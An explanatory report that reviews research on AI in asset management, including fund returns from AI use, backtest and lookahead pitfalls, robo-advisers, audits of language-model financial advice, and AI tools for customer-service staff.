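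High measured reliance may also partly reflect a concentrated portfolio. Adding 14 variables to a regression raises the share it explains even if they are random numbers, and the increase is larger for a fund with few holdings. With 51 holdings, 14 random variables would add about 28 percentage points on average, compared with the study's average reliance of 26 points. The test for adoption corrects for this, but the performance results use the uncorrected measure. Comparing the same funds before and after 2022 helps only if concentrated portfolios would otherwise have done equally well in both periods. That may not hold, because a handful of technology companies drove much of the market's rise after 2022.

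If using ChatGPT caused the extra returns, they should shrink in quarters with more ChatGPT outages. In conference slides from May 2025, Sheng and colleagues report this pattern when they adjust returns only for movements in the whole market. When they also adjust for company size and value, they find no clear difference. The upper end of the 2–4% range comes from those fuller adjustments, so the lower end has better support.

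### Fixed rules and human discretion

Standardising an investment process means writing down which facts count, how much weight each gets and what triggers a trade. Suppose a $1 billion fund replaces analysts who cost $3 million a year with rules that cost $1 million a year to run. The manager saves $2 million a year, or 0.2% of the assets. If the rules lower the fund's annual return by 0.2 percentage points, clients lose as much as the manager saves. Labour savings are small next to investment returns, so the quality of the decisions matters far more than the cost of making them.

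Rules can improve decisions by making them consistent. Two analysts may value the same company differently, and the same analyst may value it differently on different days. A formula gives the same answer every time, and a fund can test it on past data. But a mistake in the formula affects every holding, whereas analysts' separate mistakes partly cancel out.

Much of what fund managers do is regular enough to copy. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that a neural network predicted about 71% of mutual funds' decisions to buy, sell or hold a share, in research led by a Harvard Business School professor. The researchers trained it on rolling five-year periods between 1990 and 2023. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%, but this is too low a benchmark because managers may hold most of their positions in a typical quarter. If they held 60%, a program that always answered "hold"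 would score 60%. A fund that perfectly copied an average manager would earn only an average manager's return, though it could charge a lower fee.

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic hedge funds, which follow rules, with discretionary ones, where people decide. Three of the four researchers worked for or advised Man Group, an investment company that runs systematic funds. The study covered 9,137 funds from 1996 to 2014, according to LeCompte in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*. Among funds that trade on economic trends, systematic ones earned an alpha of 4.9% a year after costs, against 1.6% for discretionary ones. Among share funds, the figures were 1.1% and 1.2% respectively. These figures account for the costs of staff, data and computing to the extent that clients pay for them. However, hedge funds choose whether to report their returns,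 and unsuccessful ones often stop reporting.

Simona Abis found that among US share funds from 2000 to 2017, quantitative funds beat discretionary ones outside recessions but did worse during them, according to the CFA Institute's summary of the study. Abis used the funds' actual returns, which reflect trading costs. The period contains only two recessions, lasting 26 months in total, so the recession result could owe a lot to the 2008 financial crisis. That result fits the evidence from car loans, where automated approvals did worse after the pandemic began.

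Most of the funds in these two comparisons used older formulas. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* looks at newer methods by measuring how closely each fund's trades follow a machine-learning model's signals. Its abstract reports that the top tenth of funds on this measure beat the bottom tenth by 2.4–3.0% a year after adjusting for risk, more than twice the gain from simpler linear models. Part of the lead came from lower expenses and careful trading, which well-run funds might have had anyway. SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) reports that the effect was stronger in smaller funds, the reverse of what Sheng and colleagues found among hedge funds. It also reports that managers did best when they combined the signals with their own judgement.

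### How tests on past data mislead

A backtest applies a strategy to old prices to see what it would have earned. It is cheap and fast, but it can in several ways show a profit that no investor could have made.

**Trading costs.** *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested a strategy in which GPT-4 judged whether news was good or bad for a company. The strategy earned 0.34% a day before trading costs, enough to more than double an investor's money in a year. But a trader who replaces the whole portfolio every day buys and sells each holding, so a cost of 0.17% per trade would wipe out the profit. SMU also warns that following machine-learning signals mechanically can mean constant trading at prohibitive cost.

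**Trying many strategies.** Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated strategies that each earn nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in yearly returns. Over ten years, luck alone would give the best of them an average return of about 10% a year. A reader who sees only that strategy will think it works. AI makes this problem worse because an agent can write and test 1,000 variations in the time a person once needed for a few.

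A 2023 study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* used machine learning to choose mutual funds, but its program used the next month's returns where it should have used the current month's. Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the error in *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds*, in a notice on their program files. IFA, which sells advice on index funds, reports that the original alpha was 2.4% a year. Correcting the error cut it by about 1.4 percentage points, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from luck.

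Santos and colleagues report that they can restore the result by training on quarterly data, rebalancing every quarter and tuning the model differently. They may be right, but they chose these changes after the first version had failed and tested them on the same data. This is a small-scale case of trying many strategies, so returns from later years would be a better test. Betting on the predicted winners and against the predicted losers still earned a significant alpha after the correction, but investors cannot use that strategy because they cannot borrow and sell ordinary mutual fund shares.

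**Training data from the test period.** Language models create a subtler version of this problem. If someone asks a model trained in 2024 whether to buy a chipmaker's shares in January 2023, its training data may already show that the shares soared. The model can then draw on that outcome even if the program has no errors and the prompt contains only old news.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how far a model's forecasts reflect exposure to the outcome during training. For Meta's Llama 3.3, whose training data end in December 2023, the measure was clearly positive before that date and fell to almost zero in the following year. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) estimated how much such memorization affects trading returns. They searched for prompts that draw out memorized information about a company and date, then reduced its influence on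 the model's answers. Across five fairly small models trading shares in five very large companies, the largest average correction to a model's returns was −67.1%. For the three larger models, returns in 2025, after the training data ended, barely changed, which suggests that the method removed memorized information and left most of the models' real skill intact.

Researchers have other remedies, each with a drawback. They can hide companies' names, but a model may still recognise a company from its products or sales figures. They can also train a separate model for each year, excluding anything written later. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this, training each version on about 100 billion word fragments. This approach is expensive, and that amount of text is a small fraction of what commercial models are trained on. The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training ended, but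 this gives the newest models the shortest test periods, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck.

### Results with real money

Actual fund returns avoid most of these problems. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) identifies hedge funds that use AI to predict prices and generate trades, and compares their reported returns with those of other hedge funds. The sample covers 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024.

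Before 2017, hedge funds that used AI earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds, or roughly 6 points a year, according to Chen, Sialm and Xu's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (NBER, 2026). After that, their lead was too small to distinguish from zero. The monthly lead shrank by about 0.06 points a year, and early adopters lost it too. Grossman and Stiglitz's theory predicts this pattern when a cheaper research method spreads. Chen, Sialm and Xu also found that AI funds beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 points a month, which makes it less likely that the lead existed only because better companies used AI.

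The AI funds made up 2.7% of the hedge funds in 2023 and held about $12 billion in 2024. They mostly traded easily sold assets based on economic trends. The researchers identified them from the funds' own descriptions, so a fund that used AI without saying so would have counted as a non-AI fund and narrowed the measured gap between the two groups.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the gains that Sheng and colleagues report after 2022. Chen, Sialm and Xu study funds in which AI drives the trading, mostly with classical machine learning, while Sheng and colleagues study companies whose managers use a language model to help pick shares. Language models could have restarted the cycle. But the evidence that the earlier advantage disappeared rests on firmer data than the evidence for a new one, because Chen, Sialm and Xu used the returns that funds reported, whereas Sheng and colleagues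 reconstructed returns from disclosed holdings.

An AI agent that trades its own account needs a long record before anyone can judge it. A rough formula gives the number of years:

- years needed = (2 × typical yearly swing around the benchmark ÷ alpha)²

An agent that truly beats its benchmark by 3% a year, with a typical annual swing of 10 percentage points, would need about 44 years of results to distinguish its skill from luck. Short contests are almost uninformative. If ten agents with no skill and the same swing traded for one month, the winner would typically finish more than 4% ahead of the benchmark, or over 60% annualized. A fund could learn faster by randomly assigning thousands of separate decisions to an agent or its existing team and comparing their results after trading, computing and staff costs.

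### Do share prices become more accurate?

If alpha is mostly a transfer, society can gain only from cheaper research or better prices. ChatGPT outages provide some evidence on prices because their causes are unrelated to the companies being traded. The study in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Prices also moved less, which suggests that informed investors were trading less. The researchers conclude that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run, but this is less certain than the fall in trading because an outage of a few hours cannot show a long-run effect directly.

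Sheng and colleagues also found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient but at first widened the information gap between those funds and everyone else. Dealers who fear trading against better-informed investors set a larger difference between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors can pay more to trade even as prices become more accurate.

The benefit also depends on which information prices reflect. A trader who learns next quarter's earnings a day early can make money, but getting that information into prices a day sooner hardly helps anyone decide whether a company should build a factory. Huang and You (2026) argue that AI may push fund managers towards such short-term information. A forecast of next quarter's earnings pays off quickly and with little risk, while a two-year forecast exposes the investor to many other shocks before it pays off.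 If AI mainly makes short-term work easier, managers have a reason to spend less time on the long-term analysis that companies' investment decisions depend on.

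## Judging automated advice for small investors

A small investor can gain from better advice without other investors losing, and robo-advisers sell this kind of improvement. For example, someone who moves her savings from two companies' shares into a broad fund takes less risk for about the same expected return. By contrast, a fund manager's alpha (return above the market's, adjusted for risk) comes mostly from other investors.

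### How a robo-adviser works

*Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes the basic service of Wealthfront, a US company, in the mid-2010s. A new client answers questions about her age, income and savings, and about what she would do in hypothetical investment situations. Software converts her answers into one of 20 risk scores. Each score has its own model portfolio, a fixed mix of ten funds holding shares, bonds, property and commodities. The company buys the funds without asking her to approve each trade.

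Market movements then pull the portfolio away from its target, and the software rebalances it. Suppose a client's target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and she starts with $10,000. If shares rise by 20% and bonds stay flat, she has $7,200 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares now make up 64%. The software sells $480 of shares and puts the money into bonds.

Some robo-advisers also sell funds that have fallen below their purchase price and buy similar ones, so the client keeps nearly the same investment and can deduct the loss from her taxable gains. This mostly postpones tax, because the replacement fund's lower purchase price means a larger taxable gain later. Any tax she does save is a transfer from the government.

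These rules need little or no machine learning, so the main studies of robo-advisers have aged better than studies of early chatbots.

### Where the benefits could come from

Lower fees are the easiest benefit to calculate. Suppose a client invests $100,000 for 30 years and earns 6% a year before costs. The table compares three ways of holding the same index funds, ignoring tax and inflation.

| | Yearly cost | Value after 30 years |
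|---|---|---|
| She buys the funds herself | 0.10% | $558,000 |
| A robo-adviser charges 0.25% | 0.35% | $520,000 |
| A human adviser charges 1% | 1.10% | $420,000 |

The robo-adviser leaves her $100,000 richer than the human adviser would, but $38,000 poorer than if she had invested the same way herself. Its lower fee is an efficiency gain only if it uses fewer resources than the human adviser. Any part of the human adviser's 1% fee that was profit is a transfer to the client.

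Diversification benefits an investor even if the fee stays the same, because one company's bad news matters less to someone who owns shares in a thousand companies. Automated rules can also prevent costly habits, such as selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. Part of what an investor loses through bad trades goes to the people she trades with, so part of what she gains by avoiding those trades is a transfer from them.

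Software can serve people whom human advisers turn away. A 1% fee on a $20,000 account brings in $200 a year, which pays for very little of a professional's time. InvestmentNews' *71% of U.S. households fall below the $100,000 asset threshold for advisers* (2016) cites research in which only 8% of advisers served households below that threshold.

### A portfolio tool in India

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that an Indian brokerage launched in July 2015. It takes the shares a client already owns, can add up to 15 others, and uses three years of daily prices to find the mix with the best expected return for its risk. The client can then place all the trades with one click. Unlike a full robo-adviser, the tool does nothing more until the client uses it again, and the median user used it only once.

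Users of the automated advice had more than twice as much money in their accounts as other clients and traded more often, so comparing the two groups would have been misleading. D'Acunto and colleagues instead compared each user's behaviour in the month before and the month after they started using it.

The results depended on how many stocks a client held at the start. Clients with one or two roughly doubled that number, their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients with more than ten sold a few holdings and paid more in trading fees, but their returns did not improve. Across all users, trading fees rose by about 15%. The tendency to sell winners sooner than losers fell by about 30%.

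A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effect of whatever led someone to try it. A client who had just decided to take investing seriously might have bought more shares even without the tool. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore used the brokerage's marketing calls to compare clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who did not pick up when advisers called the same day.

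This is better, but it leaves out people who answered but declined, so the users still partly selected themselves. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would have reduced this problem.

In the phone comparison, clients with few shares again bought more, and the bad habits again weakened. But volatility did not measurably fall, which undermines the main argument for the tool. Returns relative to the market rose by 3.1 percentage points in a single month, six times the before-and-after estimate. Diversification lowers risk, but there is no obvious reason it would raise returns that fast, so luck or selection probably explains much of the increase.

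### Vanguard's clients before and after

In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) examined a full advice service run by the US fund company Vanguard. The 55,202 clients in their sample had managed their own Vanguard accounts before joining the service between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. The median client was 65 and had about $408,000 invested, so few of them were small investors.

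The Sharpe ratio in the last row of the table is a portfolio's expected return minus the risk-free return, divided by the portfolio's volatility.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds, as a share of fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
| International funds, as a share of fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |
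| Sharpe ratio | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The average Sharpe ratio rose by 16%, and the average improvement for an individual client was about 11%. Expected returns fell slightly, so all of the improvement came from lower risk. These figures are estimates based on how each holding tends to move with the world market, and clients' actual returns may have differed.

The fee reduction that Rossi and Utkus report covers only the funds' own charges. Vanguard also charged up to 0.30% a year for advice, so a typical client's total cost rose from 0.23% to as much as 0.40%, or about $690 a year more on the median account. The formula for expected returns omits costs. The ratio of average return to average volatility improves by 12% before costs, but by less than 5% after the funds' charges and the full advice fee are subtracted.

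Clients also saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450. They assume that the clients were still working and earned $72 an hour, though many were old enough to have retired.

The clients who gained most had previously held few shares, a lot of cash or few international funds. Some of them may have set that cash aside for a house or a medical bill, in which case investing it was not an improvement.

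Rossi and Utkus tried to deal with self-selection by comparing the same people before and after they adopted automated advice, and by adjusting for conditions in each month. They call the results "descriptive rather than causal". The algorithm placed the trades that created the new portfolios, but nobody knows what these clients would have done without it. People close to retirement who seek advice might otherwise have bought a balanced fund. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant there.

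### How much comes from automation?

A target-date fund is a useful comparison for a robo-adviser. It holds a mix of shares and bonds, rebalances automatically and moves money out of shares as the client's retirement approaches. It can cost little more than the index funds inside it. A good experiment would randomly offer savers a robo-adviser, a target-date fund or neither. Neither the Indian study nor the Vanguard study made this comparison.

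Reher and Sokolinski come closer to isolating the effect of automation, because Wealthfront's clients had no access to a human adviser. In July 2015 the company cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. Among clients who joined afterwards, the share from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution roughly doubled, rising by 16 percentage points, but the poorest fifth still did not join.

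Reher and Sokolinski estimated the new clients' gains by comparing 1,913 self-managed portfolios with the ones Wealthfront would have given the same people, and using both in a model of lifetime saving. Access to the service was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption. It was worth 1.7% to people over 55 but only 0.6% to those under 35, many of whom would eventually have saved the old $5,000 minimum. Removing either the better diversification or the additional return from bonds would have made the gain 70% smaller. Exposure to the stock market hardly mattered because clients already had it.

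Reher and Sokolinski conclude that a robo-adviser does more than a cheap share index fund or a target-date fund. They are right about the share fund, but index funds can hold bonds too. Their stronger argument is that Wealthfront adjusted portfolios to wealth as well as age, which added about as much value as adjusting for age alone. Wealthfront also waived its management fee on accounts under $10,000, so most of the new clients paid none and the company covered part of the cost of their gain.

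Automation probably helps most by getting people to act. Rossi and Utkus cite a German study in which very few households followed the unbiased advice they received. A robo-adviser's client has to agree only once, and the software then carries out the advice. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from a portfolio that anyone could buy for about 0.1% a year, and automation helps by getting people to buy it and leave it alone.

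### The business of small accounts

D'Acunto and colleagues report that in 2017 Wealthfront managed about $9 billion for 171,000 customers, an average of about $53,000 each. A 0.25% fee on that is about $130 a year. If advertising cost $300 per new client, recovering it would take more than two years of fees, even if the service cost nothing to run. The average paying client brings in somewhat more than $130, because regulatory filings also count people who registered but never invested. At the same rate, a $5,000 account would bring in $12.50 a year, less than the likely cost of one long phone call. Wealthfront presented its lower account minimum as a bet that small clients would grow into profitable ones.

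Established firms can sign up robo-advice clients more cheaply because they can draw on their existing customers. Vanguard and Charles Schwab started robo-advisers in 2015 and quickly overtook Wealthfront by moving money from their existing services. By February 2019 Vanguard's service managed $115 billion, more than all other US robo-advisers combined. Growth in the industry's assets therefore overstates how many new people it reached.

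A large customer base did not guarantee banks success in robo-advice. In 2024, JPMorgan closed its robo-adviser and Goldman Sachs handed its robo-advice clients to Betterment, an independent rival. The Swiss bank UBS agreed to buy Wealthfront for $1.4 billion in 2022, but the companies cancelled the deal within months.

Many providers now combine software with people. At Vanguard, clients with less than $500,000 had no dedicated adviser and mostly spoke to an adviser only when they joined. Those with $500,000 to $1 million had a dedicated adviser, and those with over $1 million had a more experienced one with fewer clients. After four years, 76% of the lowest group were still with the service, compared with 83% of the middle group and almost 90% of the top group.

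Wealth alone doesn't explain this pattern, because within each group wealthier clients were more likely to leave. Human contact may therefore help keep clients, but it also brings back the labour cost that made small accounts unprofitable.

### Language models as advisers

More than half of adults in the United States and Britain have asked an AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan. A chatbot can discuss matters that a fixed questionnaire leaves out, such as whether to repay a loan before investing. But if the chatbot only gives advice, the client still has to act on it, as in the German study.

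In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice, gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated the lives of people who followed the answers. GPT-5.2's advice was broadly sensible. It would lead people to own more diversified share funds, hold fewer shares as they aged, and keep larger emergency savings.

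The advice also differed between men and women. MIT Sloan reports that women who followed it would have about $50,000, or 4%, less at age 60. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two thirds of the gap in recommended shares to differences in what men and women wrote. The other third is harder to defend because it appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests.

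*One Size Fits None* (2026) concludes that current language models are probably not suitable as advisers. Suitability rules require an adviser to consider how much risk a client is willing and able to take. The models tested relied mainly on one fact about the client and largely neglected age, income, investment period and need for ready cash.

In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They used 800 real US households that had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. In the wider survey, 41% of people chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave each model the same household twice, changing only that answer.

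Changing the answer on the four-point scale moved the recommended share of savings in stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by no more than about 4 points on average. For someone with $50,000, choosing the next answer on the scale would move roughly $10,000 to $14,000 into or out of stocks.

Age had some effect on the models' advice. At the highest risk rating, the models recommended 85% stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those over 60. But at the lowest rating, two of the models recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth.

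An ordinary robo-adviser has a similar weakness if its risk score depends heavily on one answer. Human advisers seem to react less to a client's stated risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a language model responded to it about three times as strongly as people did. But other research finds that advisers often give similar portfolios to very different clients, so reacting less doesn't make their advice better.

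Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. Asking a clarifying question worked much better. When a client had picked the wrong answer and then corrected it, the unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully to clients who had really changed their minds. The replies in this test were scripted and unambiguous, so clarifying questions would probably help less in real conversations. The audit tested only a recommended percentage, so it could not catch a wrong tax rule or an invented fund.

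### When the adviser sells its own products

The Indian tool was free, but the brokerage earned fees when clients traded, and the brokerage also chose which extra shares the tool could recommend. Clients who were already well diversified paid more in fees and got no better returns, so their extra fees look more like a transfer to the brokerage than payment for useful advice.

The way an adviser divides up a portfolio can also hide a conflict of interest. Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advice fee but kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had misled clients about this. Holding 10% of a portfolio in cash that earns 4 percentage points less than the other investments costs a client 0.4% of the portfolio a year, more than Wealthfront's fee.

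An adviser that sells its own products doesn't always harm clients. Vanguard's service put clients mainly into cheap index funds, and the charges on their funds fell by more than half. The useful test is to compare the recommended portfolio's total cost and risk with those of the cheapest similar portfolio from any provider.

Language models make automated advice harder to check, because a provider can give a model instructions, hidden from the client, to favour certain products. A regulator could adapt the method of Bakshi and colleagues by submitting the same client profiles with and without those instructions, then comparing the costs of the recommended products.

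## Measuring AI that helps customer-service staff

Human contact may help robo-advisers keep their clients, but it is expensive. AI can save employees time by suggesting replies, writing notes or improving training, while a person stays in charge of the conversation. Researchers usually judge such tools by how long an employee spends on each customer contact (handling time), and check that service has not got worse. Shorter handling time saves the employer money only if it cuts payroll or uses the freed time for other useful work.

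### AI feedback for trainers at a pension manager

The most detailed evidence from finance concerns software used by the trainers of call-centre staff, not by the staff themselves. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a large Western European asset manager whose customers mostly call about their pensions. Employees meet a trainer about every two weeks. The trainers used to prepare by listening to three calls per employee. In 2023 the company gave them software that analyses every call and records its topic, how long the customer was on hold, and habits such as filler words. The software sorts calls into categories that the company chose in advance, and it generates no text.

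Two of the five teams started using the AI in May and two in July, while the fifth did not have it until November. Fouarge and colleagues compared how the teams changed, using about 188,000 calls handled by 147 employees. The phone system assigned calls at random, so employees could not improve their figures by picking easy ones.

Average handling time fell by about 61 seconds, just under 10% of the original 636. About half of the reduction came from less talking and most of the rest from less time on hold. The estimate was higher, at 92 seconds, before Fouarge and colleagues adjusted for experience, because the teams that got the software had more newcomers, who would have become faster anyway.

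Customer satisfaction rose by 0.4 points from an average of 8.2, but customers rated only 7% of calls and the increase was barely distinguishable from chance. The company doesn't track resolution rates, because staff eventually resolve nearly every query. Counting the customers who had to call again would have been a useful check.

The design's main weakness is its small number of teams. Only one team went without the software throughout, so any other change in that team could be mistaken for an effect of the software. Fouarge and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the company had introduced the software employee by employee, which probably makes the result look more precise than it is.

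### Suggested replies at a software company

The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), comes from outside finance. It followed 5,172 support staff, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small US businesses by chat. The study tested an AI tool that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents, and staff could edit or ignore its suggestions. The tool was built on GPT-3, a 2020 language model several generations behind current ones, and most staff who received the tool got it in late 2020 and early 2021.

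Managers tended to give the tool first to people who were already more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each person's results before and after getting the tool, and subtracted the change among staff without it. With the tool, staff resolved 0.30 more issues per hour, a 15% increase from 1.97. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose slightly from 82%, but the rise could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction did not change. Customers asked for a manager about a quarter less often.

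Handling time fell by only 8.5%, which alone would let someone finish about 9% more chats per hour. Most of the remaining gain came from staff handling more chats at once. Bank staff on the phone can speak to only one customer at a time, so they probably wouldn't get that part of the gain.

### Smaller time savings in later trials

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test of similar size that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran in early 2024. In the four-week trial, the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 service staff an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The staff had all been in the job for less than a year and handled returns, refunds and similar requests by chat.

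Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but total chat time by only 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change that share. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave staff no new powers. It could help them explain the refund rules, but it did not let them grant a refund that was against those rules.

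The time saving was small partly because staff used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Because access was assigned at random, it can serve as an instrumental variable for use. Access raised an employee's average daily usage rate by 25 percentage points, so dividing the 1.1% time saving by 0.25 gives a saving of about 4% from actual use. For a company deciding whether to buy such a tool, the 1.1% figure is the better guide unless the company can get staff to use the tool more often.

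Even that figure may overstate the labour saved. Staff handled an average of 2.7 chats at once, so shortening a chat by a minute saves much less than a minute of work. The time staff spent typing did not measurably change.

Later results also depend on what the researchers timed. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 service staff. AI suggestions helped the staff reply 22% faster, but they also sent more messages, so their working time did not necessarily fall by 22%. Customers who complained repeatedly, for example about failed deliveries, were hardly any happier. When a chatbot had already failed to help, a very fast reply could make customers suspect they were still talking to a machine.

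*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Airbnb of software that writes notes during a conversation. Sites that adopted it cut working time per case by 3% compared with other sites, and customer satisfaction did not change. Note-writing fell from 10% of working time to 3%, so counting only the time saved on notes would have suggested a gain more than twice as large. The comparison sites already had software that summarised the conversation at the end, which may explain part of the difference.

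In August 2024 Alibaba also tested a system that handled standard requests itself under staff supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that service became faster without a material change in quality. None of these trials used a 2026 model. Current assistants make fewer mistakes and can look up customer records themselves, so they may save more time.

### Do new employees gain most?

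All three main studies found the largest time savings among new or weaker staff.

| | Newest or weakest staff | More experienced or strongest staff |
|---|---|---|
| Handling time (Fouarge and colleagues) | −17% (up to 4 months in the job) | −7% (5 months or more) |
| Issues resolved per hour (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | +36% (bottom fifth by skill) | No clear change (top fifth) |
| Chat time (Ni and colleagues) | −5.7% (bottom fifth by rating) | No clear change (top fifth) |
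| Customer rating out of 5 (Ni and colleagues) | +0.81 (bottom fifth) | −0.28 (top fifth) |

Newcomers have more to learn, and the software passes on what experienced colleagues already know. At the pension manager, new staff saved 149 seconds per call on the topics they had found hardest. They saved less time on other topics, and that saving could have been due to chance. At the software company, people who had the tool from their first day resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate others took eight to ten months to reach. Staff who had used the tool for a few months stayed faster when it broke down, which suggests they had learned from it.

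The size of the gain for newcomers is less certain. The 17% in the table is a saving of 131 seconds, with a margin of error from about 50 to 210 seconds. An earlier account of the same project on IAB-Forum, the website of a German research institute, put the saving at 73 seconds.

The losses among the best staff matter because these people often handle the hardest cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small declines in resolution rates and customer satisfaction among the most skilled staff. At Alibaba, customers served by the top fifth of staff came back with the same problem 0.9 percentage points more often. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant encouraged these employees to switch between chats, since they spent longer away from each conversation and took longer to reply in its later stages.

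Luck may explain part of the Alibaba pattern. Ni and colleagues ranked staff by their ratings over the previous four weeks, an average of about 33 per person. Some people land in the bottom fifth after a run of angry customers, and their ratings recover without any help. Comparing them with equally low-ranked colleagues who lacked the assistant should remove this effect. But the ratings of the bottom fifth with access rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the 0.81 points that Ni and colleagues attribute to the assistant. If both figures are right, the ratings of low-ranked colleagues without it barely recovered, which would be surprising.

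AI also does not always help beginners most. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, notes that field experiments have produced conflicting findings about who benefits, and that the result depends on how the tool fits into the work.

### How calls to a bank differ

Alibaba's staff mostly handled parcels and refunds, while the software company's staff handled payroll settings and passwords. Banks and insurers have some duties that these studies did not test.

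Bank employees have to confirm who is calling before discussing an account, and the rules may also require them to read out certain warnings. If these steps take two minutes of an eight-minute call, a tool that shortens the other six minutes by 10% shortens the whole call by only 7.5%. Some callers also have to explain their problem again after each transfer, according to Deloitte's (2026) survey of 100 US bank customers and 30 executives. Automatic notes could save more time on transferred calls. At Airbnb, they cut working time by up to 9% in complex cases that passed through three or more employees.

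An employee who is not a licensed adviser can usually explain how a pension works but cannot give regulated advice on what a particular customer should do with it. An AI-suggested reply that includes such advice could make the bank liable, so staff need time to check replies before sending them.

A longer call is sometimes better, for instance when a customer is about to send her savings to a fraudster. Suppose an employee costs $20 an hour and an AI tool saves a minute per call, worth about 33 cents. If the tool also leads to one extra $500 mistake in every thousand calls, those mistakes cost 50 cents per call, more than the time saved is worth. An average satisfaction score would not reveal such rare errors.

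Few banks have published tests of how these tools affect their staff's working time. Bank of America is giving its service staff real-time suggestions, according to Banking Dive. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, developed at the British bank NatWest, that questions vulnerable customers and routes their cases. The agent classified past cases 30.6% more accurately, but that result does not measure staff time. A randomised trial at a large financial organisation in Uganda, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, is due to run until the end of 2027.

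### From minutes saved to paid hours

A percentage gain in speed is larger than the resulting percentage cut in hours. If staff resolve 15% more issues per hour, each issue takes about 87% of the previous time (1 ÷ 1.15), a saving of 13%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly estimate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours.

Handling time has to be converted differently, because staff don't spend their whole shift with customers:

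- share of paid time freed = share of shift spent on contacts × cut in handling time

If staff spend 70% of their shift handling customer contacts, a 10% cut in handling time frees at most 7% of their paid time. They spend the other 30% of the shift on breaks, training, paperwork and waiting for the next call.

The pension manager's staff took about 22 calls a day at 636 seconds each, a total of 3.9 hours. Saving 61 seconds per call frees about 22 minutes a day, less than 5% of an eight-hour shift. The average number of calls per day did not measurably change, because it depends on how many customers ring. The company gains only if staff use the 22 minutes for emails and administration, or if it needs fewer people.

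Repeat contacts can cancel a small time saving. Among the top fifth of Alibaba's staff, return visits rose by 0.9 per 100 chats, which adds about 1% to the workload. That is nearly as much as the assistant saved in chat time across all staff.

Employees may also receive part of the gain. At the software company, managers estimated that bonuses, which depended on targets such as chats per hour, made up 20–40% of typical take-home pay. If faster work earns larger bonuses, the cost per issue falls by less than the hours per issue, at least until the company raises its targets.

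### Peaks, turnover and training

Call centres need enough staff for their busiest hours. Suppose 100 people work eight-hour shifts. They are all busy during a two-hour peak and 60% busy for the other six hours, so they spend 70% of the day on calls. If every call becomes 10% shorter, the time saved is 7% of paid hours, but the payroll falls by 10% because 90 people can cover the peak. If the tool speeds up only the simple calls that arrive in quiet hours, the centre still needs 100 people and saves nothing. At the pension manager, the number of calls handled rose only at the upper end of the distribution, which suggests that faster calls helped mainly in busy periods.

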